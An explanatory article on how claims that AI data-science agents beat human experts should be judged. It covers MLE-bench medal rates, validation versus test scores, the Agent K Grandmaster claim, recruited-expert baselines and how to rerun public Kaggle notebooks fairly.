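# Comparing AI data-science agents with human experts: baselines, compute budgets and what small gains show

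## Background: data-science agents, Kaggle competitions and the claim to beat experts

A data-science agent uses a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces text and code in reply to a prompt) to write, run and revise the code of a data-analysis or prediction pipeline with little or no human help. The pipeline cleans the raw data, selects which features to use, trains one or more predictive models and combines their outputs into the finished predictions. Until recently, specialists did this work by hand, and many of them compete on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests and ranks the entrants.

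Kaggle keeps its final rankings online, so developers can compare their agents with human entrants. They run an agent on a finished competition, place its score in the original ranking and report how many entrants it would have beaten. Claims that an agent matches or exceeds human experts usually rest on this kind of comparison.

### One cycle of an agent's work

The language model works with a scaffold, an ordinary program that sends it prompts, runs the code it returns, stores the results and, in many designs, decides what to try next. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the task given to the model and scaffold as a description, a dataset and a metric, the formula that turns predictions into a score.

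The agent reads the description and inspects the data files, then writes a complete script that trains a model and produces predictions. It cannot see the answers to the test data, so it trains on part of the labelled data and measures how well the model predicts the rest. This measurement is called the validation score. The scaffold runs the script and returns the score, or an error message if the script crashed, and the language model revises the code. The loop repeats for hours, often through dozens of versions. At the end, the agent submits one file of predictions, and a grader compares it with the hidden answers to obtain the test score.

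Du and colleagues trace their own agent through a 2013 competition on recognising birds in audio recordings. Entries were scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every positive case is ranked above every negative one. The agent's first script computed simple audio features, fed them to a standard decision-tree library and reached an AUC of 0.58. Later versions used a neural network already trained on other audio, then retrained a stronger network of the same sort on the bird recordings, adjusted the training schedule and averaged several saved copies of the model. These steps, all of which would be familiar to a human competitor, raised the AUC to 0.964.

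A second case shows that a better validation score does not guarantee a good test result. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, follows an agent for 24 hours on a competition to tell ships from icebergs in satellite radar images. The metric is log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and lower is better. The best validation loss fell from 0.1100 to 0.1025 and then to 0.0597. When a series of neural-network variants brought no gain, the agent restored an earlier saved state and trained decision-tree models on the outputs of networks it already had. The final validation loss was well below the 0.11374 required for a gold medal, according to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), but the mean test loss over ScienceFlow's three runs was 0.1349. Each run earned a medal, though the average fell short of gold. The difference between 0.0597 and 0.1349 is only a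 rough comparison, because the first figure comes from one run and the second is an average of three. The test loss in the traced run did improve alongside the validation loss. Still, when an agent picks the best of many candidates on one validation set, the winner's score on that set tends to overstate how well it will do on new data.

An agent's reported score therefore depends on how its final submission is chosen. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) distinguishes self-selection, which reports the submission with the best validation score, from oracle selection, which reports the one with the best hidden test score. Only self-selected results show what an agent could achieve on a new problem, where nobody has the test answers to guide the choice.

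### How a Kaggle competition works

The host of a competition publishes a description, training data with the answers, test data without them, the metric and the required submission format. Entrants then have weeks or months to upload predictions, often up to five times a day. The site scores each upload on one part of the test data and shows the scores on a public leaderboard while the competition runs. The rest of the test data determines the private leaderboard, which appears at the end and sets the final ranking.

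Two leaderboards are necessary because an entrant who uploads often enough can use the daily scores to tune a solution to the public part of the test data without making it better in general. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found such overfitting in Kaggle submissions, so their *MLE-bench* compares agents with the private leaderboard only. The best entrants receive bronze, silver and gold medals and, in many competitions, money.

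Entrants also share a lot of their work. They can publish notebooks, which are runnable solutions that others can copy and extend, and winners usually explain their approach in a discussion post afterwards. A leaderboard score therefore partly reflects other people's work. The shared material stays online, where developers of language models can collect it as training data.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard*, a 2025 position paper, argues that competitions deserve special weight as evidence about AI because of how they handle leakage and contamination. Leakage means that a solution uses information that would be unavailable on a new task. Contamination means that the task's data or solutions were in the language model's training data. The argument is good for a live competition, where entrants submit before anyone has published a solution, but it applies poorly to an agent that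 attempts the same competition five years later.

### MLE-bench

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, is the usual way to run agents on past competitions. To build it, Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions, dropped those organised by ordinary users, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. These cover images, text, audio, tables and other kinds of data, and their prize money averages about $26,000.

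MLE-bench grades each competition's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time models take to train. Less than two hours counts as low complexity (22 competitions), two to ten hours as medium (38) and more than ten as high (15). The 22 low-complexity competitions also serve as a cheaper test called MLE-bench Lite.

Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a competition closes. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data into new training and test sets, usually holding back 10% for testing. A local program scores the agent's file offline and finds where that score would have fallen on the private leaderboard. The agent can check whether its file has a valid format as often as it likes, but it gets no score back, so it lacks the feedback that a public leaderboard provides. The rules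 forbid the agent to look up solutions online or write down answers from memory. Its predictions must come from a model it has trained.

In the reference setup, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with one Nvidia A10, a mid-range data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and attempts each competition three times. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts whose score would have earned a medal of any colour. A high medal rate is hard to achieve. When the benchmark appeared, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions.

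### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original experiments, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle tasks, did best, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts. AIDE keeps a tree of solutions and repeatedly picks one to repair or improve. The scaffold made a large difference. With an older model, GPT-4o, AIDE won medals in 8.7% of attempts, while two general-purpose scaffolds won them in 4.4% and 0.8%, partly because they tended to stop early, sometimes after a few minutes of the 24 hours allowed.

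Scores then rose quickly. The table gives selected results on all 75 competitions. Most of these results come from the compilation in *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Agent | Language model | Hardware and time per task | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | one A10, 24 h | 16.9% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | one A100, 12 h | 29.3% |
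| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | one V100, 12 h | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | two RTX 4090, 24 h | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | Disarray (known leakage) | four models together | one A100, 24 h | 77.8% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | up to two GPUs, 24 h | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | one A100, 24 h | 70.7% |
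| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | one A100, 48 h | 76.0% |

By February 2026, several entries on the benchmark's official leaderboard scored around 60%. Disarray's 77.8% was flagged for known leakage, and the maintainers later moved it to a separate list. The official leaderboard lags behind the literature. *ScienceFlow* reproduces a copy from August 2026 in which the top score is 64.4%. The maintainers have announced a second version of the benchmark to repair faulty tasks, but Chen and colleagues still used the original 75 tasks in November.

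Most of the rise came from harder competitions. In the figures *ScienceFlow* collects, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.9% of attempts at low-complexity competitions, 8.5% at medium and 11.7% at high. ScienceFlow's own rates are 80.3%, 74.6% and 44.4%. Five of the listed systems share the 80.3% rate on the low tier, so that tier now does little to distinguish them.

MLExpert, the agent from the bird example, shows that a small model can reach this level on the easier competitions. Du and colleagues started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. With 12 hours on one H200, a much faster GPU than the A10, it won medals in 37.9% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite. Training on general coding and tool use raised that to 47.0%, and training to imitate a larger model's successful work on machine-learning tasks raised it to 62.1%.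 The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards or penalises the model according to the outcome of each experiment. The model lost 1 point for a crash, gained 1 for a bronze or silver medal and gained 2 for a gold. It also gained 0.2 if its latest score improved on the one before, and lost 0.2 if it didn't. This stage raised the medal rate to 72.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger general model, scored 77.3% in the same scaffold, a difference of one competition in 22.

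Du and colleagues removed every competition that overlaps with MLE-bench from the training tasks, so the result is not simply memorisation of the test. But MLExpert was trained specifically to win Kaggle medals, on more than 200 tasks, most of them old competitions. The gain persists in a different scaffold. When both run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, MLExpert scores 69.7% and the untrained model 42.4%. It is less clear how far the gain extends beyond contests, but on ten tasks drawn from published scientific papers, the number where the model matched the published result rose from four to seven.

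*Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest medal rate, but it counts differently. It gives Praxist medals in 60 of the 75 competitions (80.0%) and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 medals in 55 (73.3%). For each competition, the Praxist figure uses the highest-scoring officially graded attempt that passed an integrity check. This is a form of best-of-N, which means making many attempts and keeping the best. Both figures come from a single pass through the benchmark. Li and colleagues chose not to compare their results with the official leaderboard, whose entries average several runs.

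### What a claim to beat experts must answer

When agents win many medals, people may compare them with ranks of human skill such as Kaggle Grandmaster, a title that requires five gold medals. In 2024, Chan and colleagues reported that o1-preview averaged seven gold medals per pass through the benchmark. They noted that this exceeded the Grandmaster requirement but listed reasons for caution, including that agents often have newer methods than the original entrants had. Any claim that an agent beats experts should be checked for similar problems, and four questions cover most of them.

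A Kaggle leaderboard ranks everyone who entered, from professionals to beginners trying out the site, and a bronze medal can mean finishing in the top 40% of a small field or the top 10% of a large one. A high rank or a bronze medal therefore doesn't show that an agent beat a specialist who made a serious attempt at the task.

Comparisons between agents and humans also need to account for the resources each side used. Pro² Agent won 53 medals in 24 hours and 57 in 48. o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when Chan and colleagues counted a competition as won if any of eight attempts earned a medal. In the Praxist comparison, the system with a $3,054 bill for model calls won a few more medals than the one with a $38,370 bill. The leaderboard does not record whether a human entrant worked for a single afternoon or for two months of evenings.

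Every competition in MLE-bench has ended, and the best solutions are often public. Chan and colleagues concede that a language model may have trained on all of this material, including the test answers. Experts who entered at the time had no access to those solutions or answers.

Finally, the agent's margin of victory should be compared with the noise. Repeated runs of the same agent differ because the language model's output is partly random. ScienceFlow's three runs earned 54, 53 and 51 medals, so its 70.2% medal rate is indistinguishable from the 70.7% of Pro² Agent's single 24-hour run. The medal scale can add more noise. In one image competition, 150 teams share a perfect score, and *MLE-World* (2026) points out that an AUC of 0.99996 there beats 87.7% of the leaderboard but earns no medal.

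## Choosing the human baseline: leaderboards, medals and recruited experts

The statement that an agent beats human experts can describe very different results, so it helps to specify which people the agent competed with, on which tasks, and how much human help it had. Readers can check a claim such as "Working alone for 24 hours on each, the agent won medals in 70% of 75 old Kaggle competitions." This wording also shows that the agent is compared with experts only indirectly, through the scores that a medal requires.

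### Autonomous and guided work

In March 2026, a competitor from the chip maker NVIDIA won a Kaggle Playground competition with the help of language models. Playground is a series of practice contests that award no medals. Competitors used a table of customer data to predict which customers would leave a telecom company, and Kaggle ranked entries by AUC. According to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), three language models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 of the resulting models in a four-level stack, where the models on each level learn from the predictions of the level below.

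The published prompts show much of how the competitor and the language models divided the work. The competitor set the order of work, following a playbook by Kaggle Grandmasters: explore the data, build simple models, improve the input features, then combine the models. In the prompts, the competitor asked for particular kinds of model and told the language models to save every experiment's predictions in a standard format, so that later models could build on them. When using a language model in a chat window, the competitor ran its code and pasted the results back. Some ideas came from the competitor and others from the language models, which could also search research papers, forums and other people's public code for ideas. At the end, the competitor asked the language models to combine all the saved predictions and listed the methods to try.

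This result shows that a skilled competitor who directed three language models, with fast GPUs to run their code, beat every other entrant in one practice contest on tabular data. That is a strong result for guided work, but it shows little about how the same models would have done alone. It is also hard to tell how much the models added. In May 2025, NVIDIA had already described a first place in an earlier Playground contest, also won by stacking. Measuring the models' contribution would require comparing the same expert with and without them, on similar contests and for the same number of hours.

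In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of an AI system alone and tests of a person working with it measure different things. They want the field to move towards the second kind because they think testing AI against humans encourages developers to replace workers. The distinction is useful even to readers who reject that argument. The paper cites a finding by Bansal and others that improving a model's accuracy on its own can make the human-AI team less effective, because people struggle to predict what a more complex model will do. A good team result is therefore poor evidence about the agent alone, and vice versa.

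It can be hard to classify an agent's work as autonomous or guided. Clark, in *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*, describes tests at DrivenData, a company that runs such competitions. Each agent had 24 hours, and when it stopped early, the testers usually just typed "Continue". They also gave the agent a target score in the prompt and told it not to give up before reaching it, because without this the agents tended to quit after a few iterations. Clark found that impossible targets worked as well as realistic ones, so the targets seem to have helped more by encouraging the agents to continue than by giving them information. These runs can fairly be called autonomous if the description mentions the nudging, but they would have been guided if the testers had suggested trying a different type of model.

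### From a score to a percentile rank and a medal

Most comparisons turn the agent's score into a place on a leaderboard. Let N be the number of entries, including the agent's, and let R be the agent's rank, with 1 as the best. The percentile rank is then

P = (N − R) / (N − 1) × 100

The numerator counts the entries below the agent, and the denominator counts all entries except the agent's. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0. Other versions of the formula are in use, and the choice matters slightly in small fields. Clark reports percentiles that fit (N − R + 1) / N × 100, which is correct if N counts only the human entries. For rank 33 in a field of 37, this formula gives 13, while the formula above gives 11 if the agent is one of the 37.

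Kaggle awards medals by rank, with thresholds that depend on the number of teams. Chan and colleagues use the same thresholds in MLE-bench.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 |
| 250–999 | top 100 | top 50 | top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

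Suppose an agent's score would have placed it 150th among 2,000 teams. Its percentile rank is (2,000 − 150) / 1,999 × 100, or 92.5. With 2,000 teams, gold goes to the top 14, silver to the rest of the top 100 and bronze to the rest of the top 200, so the agent earns bronze. In a field of 240 teams, 19th place also has a percentile rank of 92.5 but earns silver. In a field of 80, seventh place has a percentile rank of 92.4 and earns gold.

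The sliding scale is meant to make a medal represent a similar achievement in every contest. This works if small contests attract stronger entrants on average, which is plausible for a difficult research problem with a prize but much less so for a small practice contest. Medal results should therefore be reported with the number of teams.

A medal or percentile rank doesn't show how close an agent came to the best solution. Clark measures this by dividing the agent's improvement over the organisers' starter solution by the winner's improvement over the same solution. In a contest on recognising animals in wildlife photographs, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.2 Codex) finished 20th of 573, at the 96th percentile, but achieved only 62% of the winner's improvement. In a contest on predicting who gets vaccinated against flu, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.5) finished 251st of 2,277, at the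 89th percentile, and achieved 93%. The top scores in the flu contest were so close together that finishing 250 places behind the winner made little practical difference.

### Why an offline medal differs from a real one

Medals on MLE-bench are hypothetical, since no agent took part in the original competitions, and several things may have changed in between.

Where Chan and colleagues had to make a new test set, the agent's score and the human scores on the leaderboard come from different examples. The new test set can be tiny. For a competition on finding structures in kidney images, the benchmark holds back three of the eight training images for testing, so a medal depends on those three. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions each score about the same on the new test set as on the original. The agent also has less training data than the human entrants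 had, which should put it at a disadvantage.

MLE-bench also awards medals in competitions where Kaggle gave none. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, a DeepLearning.AI article, points out that this makes an agent's medal rate impossible to compare with a person's. Chan and colleagues did not report a separate rate for the competitions where Kaggle gave medals, which would have avoided the problem.

Agents also have newer tools than the original contestants had. An agent can download a neural network trained years after the contest ended, and its language model has learned which methods turned out to work. The mix of medals in the original MLE-bench results may reflect this: o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. Gold is the rarest medal in a large Kaggle contest, so an agent of roughly medal standard should mostly win bronze and silver. A likely explanation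 is that an ordinary modern solution beats nearly the whole field in some old contests, while in others the agent gets no medal at all. Contests with few entrants, where gold is easier to win, could also contribute.

The effort of the original entrants is harder to measure. Besides beginners, a leaderboard can include people who resubmitted someone else's public notebook. Clark's results give some idea of how much the type of contest matters. In the two practice contests, the agents' final submissions ranked between the 87th and 96th percentiles. In a prize contest on scoring recordings of children's reading exercises, the same two agents came 19th and 33rd out of 37, at the 51st and 13th percentiles, and Claude Code's final submission scored below the organisers' starter solution. The prize contest's entrants may have tried harder, but the audio task may also have been harder for agents.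 Each result comes from a single run, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Still, anyone who saw only the practice contests would have greatly overestimated how the agents would do against people competing for money.

### Agent K and the Grandmaster claim

The best-known claim of expert performance based on medals is about Agent K, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and University College London. *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level* (Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues, 2024) reports that it earned the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals. The paper's title refers to Kaggle's Grandmaster rank because that rank requires five golds.

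Given the web address of a competition, Agent K downloads the data, writes code to prepare them and checks each step with automatic tests. For tabular data, it then calls an AutoML library, which selects and tunes models without a language model. For images and text, it writes and trains neural networks. It submits the predictions to Kaggle, which scores them on the original test data. This avoids the main weakness of MLE-bench's test sets, which come from new splits of the data. As Grosnit and colleagues point out, a high rank on a new split may not carry over to the original leaderboard.

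Agent K's medal count is a flawed measure of its performance. Many of the medals are for Playground and community contests, where Kaggle doesn't award any. The golds include some from contests with only 37 and 41 teams, where finishing in roughly the top four is enough. One of the silvers is from a housing-price contest that accompanies an online machine-learning course, so its leaderboard is probably full of beginners. A medal count also grows with the number of contests entered and ignores failures. Agent K finished in the bottom fifth in 11 competitions, sometimes because its training never converged or because it had set up the submission file incorrectly.

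Grosnit and colleagues also rated Agent K using Elo-MMR, which does take failures into account. Elo-MMR is a relative of the Elo system used in chess, and it treats each competition as a set of matches between all its entrants. They compared Agent K with 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. Agent K's rating of 1542 was higher than about 63% of theirs. Grosnit and colleagues call this comparable to Expert, a Kaggle rank two levels below Grandmaster.

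The paper notes that this rating still falls within the middle half of the Grandmasters in the group. This overlap supports the title less than it first appears to, because it doesn't show that Agent K performs like a Grandmaster who is trying to win. The ratings come from the competitions in the comparison, while the ranks are those that people held when the paper was written. Someone who entered three practice contests as a student and became a Grandmaster years later therefore counts as a Grandmaster with a student's results. Grandmasters who entered a practice contest for fun are also rated on those results.

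Grosnit and colleagues say that they added the word "level" because the result covers community, Playground and featured competitions, and that they did not claim the official title. They also applied the same rules to people, giving human entrants hypothetical medals wherever Kaggle had awarded none. On that basis, Agent K won more golds than 14% of the people it shared competitions with, and fewer golds than 6% of them. Counting all medals of bronze or better, it won more than 42% of them and fewer than 23%. This is a fair way to compare the agent with those people, but the medals are not equivalent to those that Grandmasters need, because the official title counts only medals that Kaggle awards.

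A later version of the paper, retitled *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, handles most of these problems better. It covers 81 competitions and lists the two kinds of medal separately. In competitions that gave real medals, an improved Agent K reached the standard for four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the Grandmaster requirement. In competitions that gave none, it reached the standard for another five golds, four silvers and twelve bronzes. Its Elo-MMR rating rose to 1694, above about 82% of 7,311 people and slightly above the median for Masters, the rank just below Grandmaster.

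The later version also tests how much newer tools helped. When Grosnit and colleagues removed every submission that used a model released after the competition's deadline, 19 of the 29 medals remained. About a third of the medals therefore depended on technology that the human entrants could not have used. One of the golds is from Give Me Some Credit, a 2011 contest on predicting which borrowers will get into financial trouble. Agent K's usual tool for tabular data combines three decision-tree libraries, none of which existed in 2011. The check doesn't remove every advantage of coming later, because the language model can still draw on information about which approaches proved successful after the contests. Grosnit and colleagues partly address this with two Playground contests that ended after the training cutoff of their most recent language model, in which Agent K beat over 88% of participants.

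The results support the claim that Agent K can complete a wide range of Kaggle tasks without help and beats most of the people who entered them. They don't support the original title's comparison with Grandmasters, which the new title omits.

### The median entrant, the winner and live competitions

The simplest comparison without medals is whether the agent beat the median entrant. In the experiments by Chan and colleagues, o1-preview did so in 29.4% of attempts. This is a useful test of whether a new agent can produce a working solution of reasonable quality, but the median entrant may be a beginner.

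The result also depends heavily on the choice of competitions. Weco AI, the company behind the AIDE scaffold, claimed in 2024 that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors. Chan and colleagues found that the best models then available would have beaten the median only about 10% of the time on MLE-bench, and concluded that their competitions were harder than Weco AI's. Both figures may well be right, but either one alone would be misleading.

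An agent can also be compared with the competition's winner. This comparison requires no assumptions about the average entrant's effort, since the winning team almost certainly tried hard. If an agent beats the winning score on the original test data, it has done better than anyone managed at the time. But the winning score is the highest of perhaps thousands on one test set, so it owes something to luck, and an agent that falls slightly short of it may be just as good as the winner. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework for comparing AI with people, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) consider requiring a system to match the best person in a sample. They prefer the 99th percentile, because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The age of the competition also matters, since an agent that beats a winner from 2014 may only have better tools.

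Entering a live competition solves several of these problems. The agent and the human entrants have the same test data and deadline, and nobody has published the winning solution yet. *CoMind* (2025) describes an agent that entered eight live competitions and submitted its predictions directly to Kaggle, so its ranks are actual leaderboard positions. In tests on past competitions, the agent could also read the discussions and notebooks that entrants had shared before the deadline. Human competitors do this too, so the access is fair, but the agent's results partly reflect the community's work.

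While a competition is running, the public rank is provisional and other teams are still improving their entries, so the final private ranking is better evidence. Few suitable competitions are live at any one time, so it takes months to collect a sample as large as MLE-bench.

The biggest difficulty is that entrants now use language models themselves, as NVIDIA's win shows, and a leaderboard does not record who did. Clark expects the top entries to keep coming from expert humans, who now have agents among their tools. A high rank in a competition held in 2026 therefore shows that an agent can keep up with people who may have agents of their own. This standard is more demanding than an old leaderboard, and it may be more relevant to an employer choosing between an agent and a data scientist. However, it cannot show how the agent compares with unaided people. Old leaderboards can, but only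 for people using the tools available at the time.

### Recruited experts

A researcher who wants to control all these conditions can recruit experts, give them the same task as the agent and time them. The evaluation organisation METR did this for RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning research tasks. Such a comparison can support a specific claim, such as that an agent does better in eight hours than professionals with a certain level of experience do in the same time. Recruiting experts costs far more than looking up a leaderboard, so the samples are usually small. The time limits are also much shorter than in a Kaggle competition, and an expert who would win over two months may not have the best result after one day.

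Recruiting people doesn't guarantee a good baseline. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between humans and AI reliably, including where developers claim superhuman performance. It also offers a checklist for designing and reporting baselines, based on research on measurement and AI evaluation. For data-science agents, the most important points are the sample, the participants' qualifications and incentives, and whether both sides had the same instructions and tools.

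The choice of participants determines which people a claim about human performance covers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Reports comparing data-science agents with humans need the same information. Burnell and colleagues recommend a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, which makes sense for measuring general intelligence. That standard would be far too easy for a claim about experts, since most adults can't train a predictive model. A Kaggle leaderboard falls somewhere between a general sample and a group of recruited experts. The number of entrants is public and many have a Kaggle rank, but they selected themselves and nobody checked their qualifications.

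Under STREAM, developers should summarise the results of a human sample with the mean or with the same measure they use for the model, and justify any other choice. For example, they should not compare an agent's best run with the average expert without explaining why.

Incentives affect how hard people try. A large prize gives entrants a reason to keep improving their work, whereas entrants in a practice contest compete for experience or fun. Recruited experts paid a flat hourly fee have little reason to keep improving a solution that already works, but an agent's scaffold will often keep the agent working until time runs out. Paying experts partly by their final score makes the comparison fairer, and researchers should report the payment scheme with the results.

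It is easier to give people and AI systems the same instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both the same task description, examples, response format and access to external tools. Clark's tests come close to this for the written material, because each agent got the documentation, data and starter notebook that the human entrants had received. One difference was that the agents' prompts included a target score, although human entrants can see the scores to beat on the public leaderboard.

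Equal tools are harder to define now that many data scientists work with an AI assistant every day. If the experts may use one, the study compares an agent working alone with a person working with AI. If they may not, the results may understate what experts used to an assistant can do in their jobs. Researchers who have the budget should test experts with and without an assistant. Others should choose the condition that matches their claim and report which one they used.

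## Running a public notebook or winning solution as the opponent

Public code is a useful compromise between a leaderboard and recruited experts, because a person has already done the work and a researcher can rerun it on the agent's data and score it with the same grader.

Rerunning the notebook gives a fairer comparison than copying the score Kaggle shows beside it. That score comes from one run on the original test data, with the libraries of the time, while an agent on MLE-bench usually faces a new test set.

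### An invented example

In this invented example, a delivery company holds a contest on predicting which parcels will arrive late, scored by AUC. The training data cover January to October, and the test data cover November and December. The best public notebook scores 0.842 on the private leaderboard. Years later, a benchmark adopts the contest. The test answers are still private, so the benchmark's developers hold back a random 10% of the training parcels as a new test set. An agent averages 0.850 on the new test set over five runs, and its makers announce that it beat the best public notebook.

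Someone then retrains the notebook on the other 90% of the parcels and scores it on the new test set. Over five random seeds, the notebook averages 0.857, and its worst run (0.855) beats the agent's best (0.853).

The two verdicts differ because the new test set is easier. Its parcels come from the same weeks as the training parcels, whereas the original entrants had to predict the Christmas rush from data on earlier months. If the new test set in another contest were harder than the original, a copied score would make the agent look worse than it is.

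### What beating each kind of notebook shows

A starter notebook loads the data, trains a simple model and writes a valid submission file. An agent that beats it has done more than get a pipeline to run. It is a weak baseline, although one agent in Clark's tests failed to beat it in the contest on children's reading.

The most upvoted notebook is often a stronger opponent, but not always. Kaggle users vote for notebooks they find useful, so a clear tutorial with a middling score can get more votes than a better solution with no explanation. Kaggle also awards notebook medals based on votes, so a "medal-winning notebook" may not have a score good enough for a competition medal.

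The best-scoring public notebook shows how well an entrant could do just by copying. In OpenVaccine, a contest on predicting how quickly RNA molecules break down, one public notebook had an error of 0.361 on the private test data, according to *Deep learning models for predicting RNA degradation via dual crowdsourcing* (2021). The winner's error was 0.342, and the top three teams all used that notebook in their solutions. An agent with an error of 0.355 would have improved on the best freely available code but still lost to the winner.

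Blends combine the predictions of several people's notebooks, usually as a weighted average. They can be hard to beat because the errors of different models partly cancel out. In OpenVaccine, averaging the top two teams' predictions would have cut the error to 0.338, lower than either team's own error. Copying a public blend can also be enough for a medal. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) describes an entry to a contest on finding abnormalities in knee scans. Kooklan's own model scored 0.872, while a copied public ensemble with one small correction scored 0.943. That put the entry 582nd of 6,299, which is normally good enough for bronze. A total of 287 teams had the same score, and many of them had probably submitted much the same code. An agent that only just reaches bronze standard in such a contest has done about as well as someone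 who copied a notebook.

Winners' released code is the strongest opponent. DrivenData requires prize winners to document their solutions and release them under an open-source licence. Zindi, another competition platform, checks that winners' code works, and its reviewers can change a winner's rank to match the score the submitted code produces (*How to Ensure a Successful Code Review*, 2024). An agent that beats a winner's code under equal conditions has beaten the best solution people found during the contest. But winning solutions are often large ensembles, like the stack of 150 models in NVIDIA's Playground win. Researchers may run only the best single model to save time, but then they should not claim that their agent beat the winner.

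All of these results mean less if the agent has read the notebook it is compared with. NVIDIA's Kaggle plugin, announced in *Nvidia-kaggle is now live and open-source on GitHub*, lets agents study top teams' write-ups and reproduce public notebooks. An agent that uses it and then beats a notebook may have started from that notebook and improved it.

### How to re-run a notebook

The researcher should write down a rule for choosing the notebook before seeing any of the agent's results. Popular contests have hundreds of notebooks, so anyone who chooses afterwards can easily find one that the agent beats. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes an archive of about 5.9 million notebooks that Kaggle publishes. The archive includes the notebooks' authors, dates and source code, so a researcher can apply the rule mechanically.

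*FlowBook* (2026), which presents a system for making notebooks reproducible, uses a written rule to select notebooks. It takes the top-voted notebooks from six monthly Playground contests and keeps the 61 that use only public data and code, run without error in a standard environment and finish in under an hour. The rule suits a study of reproducibility, but it would select weak opponents for an agent because it favours popular notebooks and excludes slow ones. A better rule for an agent comparison is to take the notebook with the highest public leaderboard score among those published before the deadline. The rule should also specify which notebook to use next if that one won't run.

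Kaggle stores a new version each time an author runs and saves a notebook, and each score belongs to one version. The researcher should record the version number, the library versions, the hardware and the container image (the packaged software environment the notebook ran in). Kaggle has a setting to always use the latest environment, according to the documentation for RAPIDS, a set of GPU libraries. A notebook run today may therefore use different software from the run that earned its score. Saving a copy of the image is also worthwhile, because Jin, Wang and Nie (2026) found in *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* that Kaggle's images disappear after two years.

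Next, the researcher should look for hidden inputs. A notebook can load trained weights, outside data, other people's predictions or features that its author computed elsewhere. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) documents such inputs for an entry that came 69th of 690. The entry blended Kooklan's measurements with the predictions of three public notebooks. Two of the three relied on the same weights, which somebody else had uploaded, so they were far from independent. The blend had an error score of 0.276, compared with 0.407 for Kooklan's pipeline alone.

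Uploaded weights cause a more serious problem on a new split. MLE-bench usually takes its test examples from the original training data. If the notebook's author trained the weights on all of that data, the model has already learned from the test examples and their answers, and its score will be too high. The researcher has to find the code that produced the weights and retrain them, or use another notebook. Stored prediction files are useless because they cover only the original test set.

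Hard-coded numbers can also depend on the old leaderboard. Kooklan chose the blend's weights and several small corrections by hand, guided by the public scores. Of 20 late corrections, 9 changed the private score in the same direction as the public one, about as many as chance would produce, so there is little reason to expect such corrections to help on a new split.

Before using the new split, the researcher can check that the notebook still performs as it originally did. Kaggle accepts late submissions to many finished contests, so the researcher can train the notebook on the full original data, submit its predictions and compare the result with the recorded score. In *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024) used Kaggle's grader this way to score their versions of expert solutions to ten old contests.

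For the comparison, the notebook must train on exactly the same examples as the agent, and the same program must grade both sets of predictions. Any validation data the notebook uses to choose its settings must also come from the agent's training set.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the run with several different random seeds. Zindi advises competitors to fix the seed so that their code reproduces their score. A fixed seed helps when checking a winner, but it hides how much the score depends on luck.

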